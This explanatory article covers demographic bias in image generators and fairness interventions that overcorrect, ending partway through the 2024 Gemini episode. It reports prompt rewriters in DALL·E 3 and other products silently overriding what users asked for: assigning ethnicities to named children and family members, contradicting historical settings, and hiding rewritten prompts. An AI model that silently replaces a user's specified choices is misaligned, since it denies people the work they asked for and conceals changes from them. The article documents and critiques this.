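# Why fairness interventions in generative models overcorrect and override what users ask for

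## What image generators draw when the prompt does not say who

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, OpenAI's GPT Image or Google's Nano Banana, produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. Many prompts ask for people without describing them. Since 2022, researchers who count the results have found that the people are mostly white and, for most jobs, mostly men. Developers have responded with fairness interventions, which are any steps they add to a model or product to change how it represents or treats demographic groups. Some of these interventions have overcorrected, meaning they also altered people whose sex or ethnicity the user had stated or was a matter of historical record.

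### What a prompt leaves open

The prompt "a doctor" specifies an occupation and almost nothing else. A novel's reader can leave the doctor's face blank, but a photorealistic picture has to show a skin colour, an apparent age and a background. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, use the linguistic term "underspecification" for this gap between what a text specifies and what a picture must show. The gap also affects details unrelated to people's appearance. One of their examples, "A man counting money in a car", leaves open the currency and the side the steering wheel is on. The prompt-writing instructions in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026), a study of how models fill in such details, list gender, age, ethnicity, hair colour, clothing colour, number of people, background, viewpoint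 and time of day as things a prompt may omit. Only a few of these matter for fairness, so "underspecified prompt" here means a prompt for a picture of people that doesn't specify their sex, ethnicity or age.

When a prompt leaves out details, an image generator fills them in from patterns in its training data, which for Stable Diffusion is billions of captioned pictures from the web. It does this for objects as well as people. *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a policy brief by Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, reports that 96% of the kitchens and all of the backyards Stable Diffusion drew were North American in style.

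Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives of them. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. The same prompt therefore gives different pictures when the starting noise differs. *Debias Anything* (2026) shows six pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made for "A face of a doctor", of which five show men and one shows a woman. With the same starting noise, the model drew six men for a firefighter. Six pictures are weak evidence of a skew. Because no single picture of a male doctor is wrong, researchers have to generate many pictures and count how often men and women appear.

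### What the audits found

Two early audits compared generated images of workers with US employment figures. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) generated 100 faces for each of ten occupations. An automatic classifier labelled 99% of Stable Diffusion's software developers as white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) covered 146 professions and captioned the images with an automatic model. Among captions for OpenAI's DALL·E 2 images that used a gendered word, about 20% mentioned a woman, while women hold 47% of those jobs in US labour statistics.

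The skew persists in models newer than the ones in those studies. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four generations of Stable Diffusion to make 8,000 pictures of people in 20 jobs. An attribute classifier, a model that guesses the sex, ethnicity or age of a person in a picture, labelled 76.4% of the people as men. Even in the ten jobs that women have historically dominated, such as nurse and librarian, it labelled 57.6% as men. The widely used SDXL drew more men (81.0%) than either of its predecessors, while its successor drew fewer (70.1%). Gupta and Brown checked the classifier by hand on only 50 pictures, but its errors would have to be very lopsided to produce a gap this large.

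Commercial products also have defaults, but not all in the same direction. In January 2026, for *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri sent four bare prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", to two products, 400 times each. Google's Nano Banana (Gemini Flash 2.5 Image) drew women 93.7% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6% of the time. A classifier labelled 96.4% of all the people white. Small changes in wording had large effects in the OpenAI product. "A human being" produced 99.2% men, while "someone" produced 72.5% women.

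Generators also differ in how they depict doctors. According to *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, women are 27.3% of US attending physicians in adult critical care, but Midjourney drew women in 9.3% of its pictures of these doctors, Stable Diffusion 3 in 19.7%, and DALL·E 3 in 78.3%. In *Seeing Is Believing?*, a study of British medical specialties, two other generators drew men in 82% of pictures, though men are 47% of the actual workforce, and neither generator produced any female general practitioners. The problem these generators share is that each draws the same kind of person too often for a given phrase, and that person is not always a man.

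Representational harm is harm caused by how a group is portrayed, rather than by denying its members a job, loan or service. An image generator that draws nearly every doctor as a white man can cause several forms of this harm.

### Why the range is narrower than the data

Much of the skew in generated images comes from the web pictures the model was trained on, but a simple comparison suggests that the model also amplifies it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared training pictures for 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion's output. Women appear in 25% of the training pictures whose captions mention an engineer, but in only 10% of the generated pictures of engineers. Across all the occupations, the output was on average 12.57 percentage points further from an even split between men and women than the training pictures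 were.

Much of that gap came from the captions. People who write captions tend to mention sex when it is unexpected. Captions included a gendered word for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics, against 30% of those of male mechanics. The word "mechanic" without a gendered word therefore appears mostly with pictures of men, and underspecified prompts use it the same way. When Seshadri and colleagues set aside captions that name a gender, the training share for engineers fell to 10%, the same as in the output. When they also limited the comparison to captions written in a style similar to the prompts, the average gap shrank to 4.35 points. The output is therefore narrower than the training data as a whole, but much closer to the part of the data that a short prompt draws on.

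Some narrowing does come from the way the model draws. Nearly all text-to-image systems use a technique called guidance. At each step of noise removal the model makes two predictions, one with the user's prompt and one with a blank prompt, and exaggerates the difference between them. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the rule, which in words is:

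guided prediction = blank prediction + *w* × (prompted prediction − blank prediction)

The number *w* is the guidance scale, and a value of 1 means no exaggeration. Developers set it higher because the pictures then match the words better and look better, though they vary less. In the idealised mathematics, guidance multiplies each picture's probability under a blank prompt by how well the picture fits the actual prompt, raised to the power *w*. Suppose the blank prompt gives men and women equally often, and pictures of men fit "a doctor" twice as well as pictures of women, by the model's own learned associations. The same trained model then draws men and women in a ratio of 2 to 1 (67% men) when *w* is 1, 4 to 1 (80%) when *w* is 2, and 16 to 1 (94%) when *w* is 4.

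Real models also drift, though less neatly than this invented case. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, varied the guidance scale for 33 occupations. On FLUX.2, a recent open model whose default scale is 4, the share of women in an occupation moved by an average of 15.9 percentage points over the range tested. At the worst setting for each occupation, the average split was about 94 to 6. Stronger guidance increased the majority's share in 96.2% of the cases tested for jobs that men dominate in the US workforce, but in 39.6% for jobs that women dominate. Kim and colleagues trace the difference to the blank prompt. These models' predictions for a blank prompt lean female, and guidance moves images away from those predictions and so toward men.

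Other drawing settings also affect the skew. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and changed only the number of noise-removal steps. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and kept rising after picture quality had levelled off. In smaller models they trained on deliberately skewed data, weak guidance and few steps could make the output less skewed than the data. They suggest that strong guidance pulls each picture toward the average of its class, which would explain why the most typical kind of doctor appears so often and other kinds so rarely. Changing these settings reduced the skew in their tests but did not remove it.

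### The layers of an image product

When someone types "a doctor" into a commercial service, the prompt rarely goes straight to an image model. Luccioni and colleagues prefer the phrase "text-to-image systems" because several components contribute to the final picture, and it is hard to tell from outside which of them caused what. In a typical product, the request passes through the layers below in order, with filters at both ends.

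| Layer | What it does | How a fairness intervention can act there |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | Reads the conversation and writes a request for a picture | Standing instructions about whom to depict |
| Prompt rewriter | Expands a short request into a fuller description | Extra words such as "female" or "Latino" |
| Image model | Turns the description into a picture | New training, edits to how the model encodes words, or steering during noise removal |
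| Filters on input and output | Block some requests and some finished pictures | Refusal, or a check of the picture followed by another attempt |

The chat model often rewrites the prompt itself, and in some newer products a single network both converses and draws. *Ethical-Lens* (2024) is a research system that adds outer layers to open image models. A language model flags prompts that don't specify gender or race and writes assigned attributes into them. Another step checks the finished picture for harmful content and can send the prompt back for revision.

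*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates interventions that change the image model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from those that change the text encoding or guidance. Where an intervention acts affects what information it can use. A rewriter inside a chat product may have access to the whole conversation. The image model behind it may receive only the rewritten description, in which case it cannot distinguish a "female" the user typed from one the rewriter inserted.

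The layers also limit what an audit can establish. When DALL·E 3 draws women as 78.3% of critical-care doctors, or Nano Banana draws women for nearly every "person", the result describes the whole product. Training data, later tuning, a hidden rewrite of the prompt or some mixture could be responsible, and counting pictures can't separate them. The Stable Diffusion studies are better evidence about models without fairness interventions, because the researchers ran those models themselves.

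### Prompts that already settle who should appear

The prompts discussed so far leave open who should appear. A fixed-demographic prompt settles this through its wording or historical setting. For example, "a white veterinarian" states the person's race, while "the Founding Fathers" implies it through history.

Many prompts fix one attribute and leave others open, so the right answer can change even when the occupation stays the same. A good set of images for "a female doctor" would show a variety of women and no men, because the prompt specifies sex but not ethnicity or age. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026) uses a standard audit prompt with slots for a demographic term, a sex and a career. The researchers either fill all the slots, as in a Korean female pharmacist, or leave one out to observe the default.

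Hutchinson and colleagues favour diverse sets of pictures as one response to open prompts, as long as the pictures also match whatever the text specifies. Models can fail to match the text even without a fairness intervention. When Bianchi and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for "a white poor person", it produced people with darker skin tones and blue eyes, because its association between poverty and dark skin outweighed the word "white". An image that contradicts the prompt is therefore not by itself evidence that a diversity measure caused the mismatch.

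Image generators can fail in two opposite ways. Under-diversification means drawing nearly identical people when the prompt left the choice open, as with the doctors above. Over-diversification means drawing a variety of people when the prompt had fixed who they are. A rule that corrects the first by adding variety whenever a prompt mentions people will cause the second, and the prompt's wording only partly helps to avoid this. "The doctors who founded the American Medical Association in 1847" fixes who should appear, since the founders were men, yet it contains no more demographic vocabulary than "a doctor", which leaves the choice open. A fairness intervention has to change who appears for underspecified prompts and leave fixed-demographic prompts alone, using only the text to distinguish them.

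## How rewriting the prompt changes who appears

Prompt rewriting automatically changes the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Suppose a user types "a firefighter". A program called the rewriter checks whether the prompt leaves the person's race or gender open and, if so, adds words such as "Black" and "female". The image model then draws a Black female firefighter, just as it would if the user had asked for one. The user usually doesn't see the added words.

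Developers can change a rewriter's instructions without retraining the image model, which is part of this approach's appeal. But the image model can't distinguish the rewriter's words from the user's, so it can't undo a wrong addition.

### DALL·E 2's added words

In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people more diverse. The company said it applied the technique when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, and gave "firefighter" as an example. It didn't say what the technique was.

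DALL·E 2 users found evidence that OpenAI's software was adding demographic words to their prompts. According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022), Richard Zhang of Adobe Research typed "a person holding a sign that says" and got a picture of a Black woman holding a sign that read "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE", and one for a stick figure produced the caption "BLACK MALE". The software had probably added the words to the end of each prompt, so the image model received "a person holding a sign that says black" and drew that. Coincidence is unlikely, because the Berkeley researcher Jamie Simon told New Scientist that image generators of the time rarely produced legible words that weren't in the prompt.

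An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed the outline, saying that when a prompt described a generic person, the system added a specific race and gender "with weights based on the world's population". The world's population was therefore the target distribution, the mix of groups an intervention aims to produce over many images. A rewriter that used those weights for every request would assign race and gender to Norwegian fishermen and Nigerian senators in the same proportions.

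OpenAI did not disclose how the system recognised an underspecified prompt, and it declined to give New Scientist access for testing. The method matters because a rewriter that only searched for words about race or gender would treat a request for the founders of the American Medical Association like a request for any other doctors.

The one result OpenAI published doesn't show how often the rewriter made that mistake. In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The evaluation also measured only added diversity, so a rewriter that attached "Black" or "female" to every prompt, including one for George Washington, could have scored just as well.

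Casey Fiesler, who studies AI ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, called the method "a band-aid" in The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*, because it left the image model's defaults unchanged. She still preferred it to a generator that drew only white men.

### DALL·E 3's rule for every person

After OpenAI added DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in October 2023, ChatGPT wrote a new prompt instead of adding a word or two to the user's. Willison (2023), in *Now add a walrus*, asked for a posh pelican with a monocle watching the Monaco Grand Prix, and ChatGPT turned this into four detailed descriptions, for a photo, an illustration, a watercolour and a vector image. When he later asked it to add bow ties to two of the characters, he used his browser's developer tools to inspect the message that ChatGPT sent to DALL·E 3. The message contained a full description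 in ChatGPT's words, a picture size and a seed (the number that fixes the starting noise), but not his own request.

Users also got ChatGPT to print the instructions it followed when writing these descriptions, which appear in The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation*. OpenAI had not officially confirmed the instructions, but different accounts received the same text. Willison thinks such leaks are very likely to be genuine, because language models are good at repeating text from earlier in a conversation.

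Under the seventh rule, ChatGPT had to "include DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person" in all pictures with people. It had to use direct terms and avoid making everyone in a given occupation the same gender or race. The rule exempted memes, the origins of fictional characters and people who don't appear in the picture. ChatGPT also had to keep the original prompt's intent.

This rule is broader than the one OpenAI announced in 2022, which covered only prompts that left race and gender open. It is also broader than the one described in OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a document on the product's risks and safeguards, in which the company says it transforms prompts that are "ungrounded", meaning they lack specific detail. The extracted rule has no such condition and no exemption for history. ChatGPT could infer from the instruction about intent that the Founding Fathers should stay white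 men, or it could follow the words in capitals. Google's Gemini ran into the same conflict in public in 2024.

A separate rule could make matters worse by removing the words that specified who should appear. To avoid pictures of real people, ChatGPT had to replace names and prominent titles with generic descriptions, so "Pope" became "religious figure" and "king" became "public figure". It could keep the person's gender and build, but the rule didn't mention ethnicity. The examples in the system card treat ethnicity inconsistently. Nelson Mandela became "a well-respected elderly black politician", which preserves his race, while Kim Jong-un became "a political leader". In the second case, ChatGPT would then have to choose a descent to follow the diversity rule.

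The wording also changed between versions. In *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes a variant in which ChatGPT had to use all possible descents with "EQUAL probability". Its six examples include both "Caucasian" and "White", so equal chances across those labels would make a third of the people white and a sixth Black. That mix doesn't match the world's population or the workforce of any particular job.

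### Over-grounding, and the version OpenAI shipped

OpenAI introduced the DALL·E 3 rules after an early trial in which the people in the pictures were mostly white, young and female. The rules then caused what the company calls "over-grounding", in which the rewriter changes details the user gave or adds unnecessary ones. Sometimes it added people to scenes or gave human traits to things that weren't human. In OpenAI's example, the user asked for tiny potato kings ruling a land of potato farms, and the rewriter put a middle-aged Filipino man with tan skin and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. The extracted rules told ChatGPT to adjust only human descriptions, so a correct instruction may not prevent this.

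Even an appropriate addition to a prompt can change parts of the picture that it doesn't describe. OpenAI tested a prompt for a concert with a male guitarist and a female violinist whose race wasn't stated. Describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist look Asian too, but describing him as African had no such effect. In another test, adding "Japanese" to the description of an old man reading a newspaper in a park changed the blurred background as well as the man.

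OpenAI compared six ways of rewriting prompts. ChatGPT used either its original instructions or instructions that OpenAI had tuned for diversity. In some of the six, a second language model then rewrote ChatGPT's prompt again. The scores give each method's accuracy on tasks that represent the behaviour OpenAI wanted.

| Second rewriting model | Original instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
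| None | 60.8 | 64.0 (the version OpenAI released) |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5 with extra training | 71.1 | 77.1 |

The tuned instructions alone raised the score for following OpenAI's guidelines by 3.2 points, and adding the specially trained second model raised it by another 13.1. OpenAI nevertheless released the version without a second model, citing trade-offs between latency (the delay before a picture appears), performance and user experience. A second model adds to the delay because it requires another round of text generation before the drawing can start.

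We can't tell from the scores whether the best version would have overcorrected less. OpenAI published only totals, and a higher total could come from changing more of the prompts that needed it, leaving more of the others alone, or both. OpenAI also warns that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

### Complaints from developers

Developers who used DALL·E 3 through its API (the interface that lets other programs call it) could read the rewritten prompts, and some posted them. In the forum thread on ethnicity, a developer had asked for a child named Kate making pizza with her friends. The rewriter changed Kate to "a jubilant Caucasian girl who shall remain anonymous" and made her friends a Hispanic boy, a Black boy, a South Asian girl and a Middle Eastern girl. The prompt hadn't specified the children's ethnicity, so adding it was roughly what OpenAI's rule was for.

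A second complaint, *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*, is a harder case. The developer who posted it was building a journaling app and had described a memory from a childhood on a farm in the early 1990s. In the rewritten prompt, the boy was Hispanic, his mother South Asian, his father Black and his younger brother white. The developer conceded that the original prompt hadn't stated anyone's race. But these were real people, and a rule that assigns a descent to each person separately ignores how family relationships limit the way people are likely to look.

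These posts are anecdotes. People post the rewrites that surprise them, and no one counted the unremarkable ones. But others noticed the same pattern. Roland Meyer, a media scholar at Ruhr University Bochum, says in Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes* that a request for "a family" may gain words such as "Black father" or "Asian mother". Demographic words also reportedly turned up as visible text in images again, as they had in DALL·E 2. Know Your Meme's *Ethnically Ambiguous AI Prompt Injection* collects DALL·E 3 pictures from October 2023 that contain garbled versions of the phrase "ethnically ambiguous".

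### What controlled tests found

Rewriting a prompt widens the range of people shown when the prompt doesn't specify who they should be. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, had four language models rewrite prompts for open image models and made four pictures per prompt. With the original wording, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew no women for eight of the job prompts and no men for four others. After rewriting, the number of job prompts with one sex missing was zero with Claude, one with ChatGPT, two with Mistral and seven with Llama. The share of people who weren't white rose from 25.4% to between 47.5% and 56.9%, depending on the rewriter.

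These language models varied the gender mix by job. They typically specified two male and two female doctors, but at most one woman among four soldiers. They also failed to account for some likely skews. The image models mostly drew "an emotional person" as a woman, but the rewritten prompts varied the emotion, age and ethnicity and did little about gender.

Peinl also tried five of the historical prompts that had gone viral because of Gemini. Historically wrong pictures were possible but not very likely, even without carefully optimised instructions. When prompts were long and elaborate, rewriting sometimes changed the result their writers had intended. Five prompts of each kind are too few to estimate an error rate, but the results suggest that a capable language model can often recognise a historical setting. Later work has tested rewriters that check the context first.

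A much larger experiment measured how much rewriting hinders people who know what they want. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) gave each of 1,893 people a target picture and at least ten attempts to reproduce it. They randomly assigned participants to DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting their prompts, or DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave the prompts unchanged. Software scored how closely each result resembled the target.

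People whose prompts went through largely unchanged did better with DALL·E 3 than others did with DALL·E 2. Silent rewriting erased 58% of that improvement. The true loss may be larger, because some rewriting still happened despite the hidden instruction against it. The target images came from marketing, graphic design and architectural photography, so the result isn't specifically about race or gender, but it shows that rewriting can worsen users' results in ordinary tasks by replacing their choices.

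### When the picture departs from the rewritten prompt

Some mismatches between a request and a picture come from the image model rather than the rewriter. In *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations*, Spennemann (2025) checked 430 pictures of museum curators and of women in creative jobs against the prompts ChatGPT had written for them. DALL·E 3 got 15.6% of the 710 specified attributes wrong. The error rate was 32.4% for age and hair, 15.0% for clothing and glasses, and lowest for name tags and clipboards.

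Spennemann compared each picture with the rewritten prompt, so these errors arose when DALL·E 3 turned that prompt into a picture, not during the rewriting. The 15.6% doesn't cover changes to race or sex, which were not among the attributes compared. For gender, Spennemann cites an earlier study in which 6.3% of 79 pictures, or about five, departed from the gender in the prompt. The age figures are less certain than the rest, because ChatGPT itself judged how old the people looked.

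Errors at this stage can also hide what a rewriter has done. The developer with the farm memory said the picture didn't show much of the diversity in the rewritten prompt. An audit therefore needs both the rewritten prompt and the picture, since either alone can mislead about how much the rewriter changed.

### Rewriting can also narrow the range

A rewriter that has no instruction to diversify will still add details, which may be stereotypical. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) compares image generators that use a large language model to process the prompt with generators that don't. Those that use one followed prompts more closely but drew a more skewed range of people, at every level of prompt complexity. The generators differ in other ways too, so the language model may not explain the whole gap. In a more direct test, the researchers removed the language model's built-in instructions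 to interpret and expand the user's text. Gender associations in the model's internal representation of neutral prompts then weakened, and the share of demographically biased words fell when the researchers decoded that representation into text.

Rewriting a short prompt can widen or narrow the range of people who appear. DALL·E 3's rewriter turned "a family" into an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children, which is more variety than most people would expect in one family. The rewriter for Google's Imagen 4 turned "a couple" into a man with short dark hair and a woman with long brown hair in a white sundress, embracing on a beach at sunset. This ruled out same-sex couples, which the prompt had left open.

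### The WORLDVIEW audit

Both rewrites come from the most detailed study of commercial rewriters, published in September 2026. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a user names a country. Its test set, WORLDVIEW, starts from 280 short English prompts for everyday scenes such as "a living room", with 20 for each of 14 subjects, including work, politics, housing and religion. The researchers translated every prompt for 31 pairings of a language with a country or region and added the place, as in "a living room in Italy" written in Italian. This produced 8,680 prompts that name a place, for a total of 8,960. Native speakers checked the translations.

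The researchers sent all the prompts to DALL·E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT Image 1.5 in April 2026, and collected the rewritten prompts and the pictures. The systems refused some prompts, which therefore produced neither. DALL·E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about mainland China, compared with under 17% of those about English-speaking countries.

#### How much a named country changes the text

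The first score, markedness, measures how far the rewritten text moves when the user names a place. A language tool called a sentence encoder turns each rewritten prompt into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The score is:

markedness = 1 − cosine similarity (rewrite of the plain prompt, rewrite of the prompt with a place)

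A score of 0 means that naming the place made no difference to the meaning of the rewritten text. Urman and colleagues averaged the score over all the prompts for each pairing. The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, at up to 0.47 in DALL·E 3, and countries in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. So when a user names no country, the rewriters produce text close to what they produce for the United States.

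High markedness isn't a fault in itself, since a living room in Egypt should differ from one in Ohio. Some of the gap may also come from language. Only the American, British, Australian and one set of Indian prompts were in English, like the plain prompts. GPT Image returned 52.6% of its rewritten prompts in other languages, and the researchers translated these before scoring them. They ruled out the length of the rewritten prompts as an explanation because it accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation.

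#### Whether the same few words keep returning

The second score, flattening, measures whether a rewriter uses the same small vocabulary for a country whatever the subject of the prompt. The researchers listed the words that each rewriter had added, and left out place names. They then gave a word a high score for a country if the rewriter added it often there and rarely elsewhere. The flattening score combines two fractions:

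prevalence = distinctive words ÷ all the different words added for that country

spread = prompts that received at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words ÷ all prompts

flattening = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

A word counts as distinctive for prevalence if its score is in the top quarter for that system. Flattening was highest, at 0.55, for Finland with Swedish prompts in GPT Image. Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three of its languages and all three systems. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest averages.

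The choice of formula affects that ranking. Urman and colleagues argue that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, but in an average, a high value on one offsets a low value on the other. For example, a hypothetical country with a prevalence of 0.18 and a spread of 0.90 averages 0.54, while one with 0.40 and 0.60 averages 0.50. A geometric mean (the square root of their product), which penalises imbalance, gives 0.40 and 0.49 and reverses the order. The Swiss and Nordic scores resemble those of the first country, with a prevalence of only 15% to 22%.

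Their spread is better evidence than the combined score. In 77% to 96% of the Swiss and Nordic prompts, the rewriter added at least one of the ten most distinctive words. For Finland these included "snow", "pine" and "birch", and for Switzerland "alps" and "chalet". The researchers then read the top words for each country and found familiar stereotypes in all three systems: pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt, desert and the thobe (a long robe) for Saudi Arabia, sombreros and mariachi for Mexico. Individual rewrites show how little the subject of the request mattered:

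| System | The request, in English | What the rewriter added |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | An opposition politician in Australia | The Sydney Opera House, and a koala in a eucalyptus tree |
| DALL·E 3 | A person doing sports in Egypt | The Nile, with the pyramids in the background |
| GPT Image 1.5 | A lawyer in Finland | Snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag |
| Imagen 4 | A person dressed for a party in Morocco | A silk kaftan with gold embroidery, and a lavish tiled courtyard house |

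#### How a rewriter turns a country into a caricature

The koala likely appears because the rewriter has to expand the user's few words into a paragraph. DALL·E 3's extracted instructions, for example, required more than three sentences of concrete detail about every part of the picture. The request for an Australian politician gives the language model little to work with except "Australia", so it adds things it strongly associates with Australia. It handles each request separately, with no record of having put a eucalyptus tree in the last one. The image model then draws what the text describes.

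Each resulting picture can be accurate, since koalas do live in Australia and people do run along the Nile. The caricature appears only across many pictures, when lawyers, weddings and advertisements in Finland all come with snow. Researchers have to count to see it, as they do with the male doctors. Peinl saw a small example when ChatGPT rewrote a prompt for an Ethiopian car and the cars came out in the colours of the Ethiopian flag.

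The rewriter therefore still influences the image when a user names a culture. When the user wrote "in Morocco", the rewriter filled in what being Moroccan looks like, down to the clothes. WORLDVIEW didn't count people by race or sex, although Urman and colleagues note that the same scores would work for gender or other social attributes.

#### Testing the rewriter apart from the image model

An image model might draw a stereotyped picture even without stereotyped words in the prompt. To test whether the rewriting itself changes the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave both the original prompts and GPT Image's rewritten versions to two open image models that have no rewriter, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev, and kept all other settings the same. They used the English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. A vision-language model then described each picture in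 words, and the researchers applied their scores to the descriptions.

Rewriting the prompt raised markedness for all four countries in FLUX.2 and for all but India in SDXL. For the United Kingdom, the median rose from 0.59 to 0.70 in FLUX.2 and from 0.65 to 0.71 in SDXL. Higher markedness alone is weak evidence of stereotyping, since any added detail can make a picture less like a plain one. The typical increase in FLUX.2 was largest for the United States.

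Average flattening rose from 0.85 to 0.98 in FLUX.2 and from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL. Some of the individual scores behind these averages are above 1, which the formula given earlier can't produce, so the scores can be compared with each other but not with those for the commercial systems. The United Kingdom had by far the largest increases, of 52% and 34%.

The particular things that appeared are stronger evidence. The table gives the share of picture descriptions that mention each one.

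| What the description mentions | FLUX.2, original prompt | FLUX.2, rewritten | SDXL, original prompt | SDXL, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Union", as in Union Jack (UK) | 11.7% | 40.1% | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| "Decker", as in double-decker bus (UK) | 5.5% | 16.1% | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| Desert (Australia) | 0.0% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 9.6% |

The same image model drew both sets, so the difference in flags and buses comes from the rewritten text. India was a partial exception, because the image models already drew bindis (forehead marks) and dhotis (wrapped garments) from the original prompts, and rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Cultural stereotypes can come from either the image model or the rewriter, so removing the rewriter would leave some in place.

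This test covered only four English-speaking countries and one rewriter, GPT-5.4 nano, a small model the researchers chose to save money. A follow-up on Switzerland kept the prompt in English both times to separate the effect of rewriting from that of language, and rewriting still introduced lederhosen and fondue. For the three commercial products, the evidence is a correlation. On average, 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in the picture descriptions were also among the most distinctive words in the rewritten prompts. The rest must have other sources, such as the image model or less distinctive parts of the rewritten text.

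### What companies disclose, and whether users can turn it off

Companies now tell developers that rewriting happens, but say little about how it affects the people in the pictures. In its current documentation, which covers models released in 2026, OpenAI says the main model "will automatically revise your prompt for improved performance". Developers can read the revised prompt in a field called "revised_prompt". None of the listed options, which include size, quality, file format and background, turns the rewriting off.

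Developers have some control over this rewriting. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes a second route, the Image API, in which a developer selects an image model directly instead of going through a main model. This avoids the main model's rewriting, though the prompt may still be changed in other ways. Developers on the first route can choose which main model rewrites the prompt, as Urman and colleagues did.

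According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, rewriting is on by default for the listed Imagen 3 and Imagen 4 models, but developers can turn it off by setting "enhancePrompt" to false. Google warns that doing so may reduce picture quality and make pictures match the prompt less closely. It returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words, so developers can't see how the rewriter changed longer prompts. Both companies' pages present rewriting as a way to get better pictures, and neither mentions race or gender.

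Disclosure has shrunk elsewhere. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but around March 2026 its system began returning an empty field in place of the rewritten prompt. In 2023, ChatGPT users could click on a picture to read the prompt behind it, as Willison did with his pelican pictures. Urman and colleagues report that by 2026, rewritten prompts were visible through APIs but not on the web interfaces most people use, and that end users typically couldn't disable rewriting.

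Those users can still try to leave fewer details for the rewriter to fill in. Someone replying to the complaint about Kate and her friends advised stating everyone's ethnicity in the prompt. This may work for a pizza party, but a user who asks for a historical figure may not think to specify a race that is already well known.

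## Gemini and Firefly in 2024, when a general rule met historical prompts

Google added image generation to its chatbot Bard on 1 February 2024 (*Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features*, 2024) and soon renamed the chatbot Gemini. It had tuned the feature to show a range of people. Three weeks after the launch, Google stopped the feature from generating pictures of people, because users had asked for America's Founding Fathers, popes, Vikings and Nazi-era German soldiers and received images of people who could not have held those roles.

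### From launch to pause

Complaints about Gemini's images spread on X on 20 and 21 February. The pictures included Black Founding Fathers, a woman as pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era, according to NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) quotes a former Google engineer who found it "embarrassingly hard" to get Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist. Another user reported that asking for more historically accurate founders made the pictures less accurate. Elon Musk, who owns X and the competing company xAI, called Gemini "woke" and "racist".

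Posts like these show that Gemini could produce such pictures, but not how often it did. The Associated Press' *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* notes that the agency could not verify which prompts produced the pictures in circulation. A user could have asked for diverse founders and left that part out of the screenshot. Google's statements removed most of the doubt about whether the fault was real. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said the company would keep showing a range of people for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, but that historical contexts "have more nuance to them" and needed further tuning.

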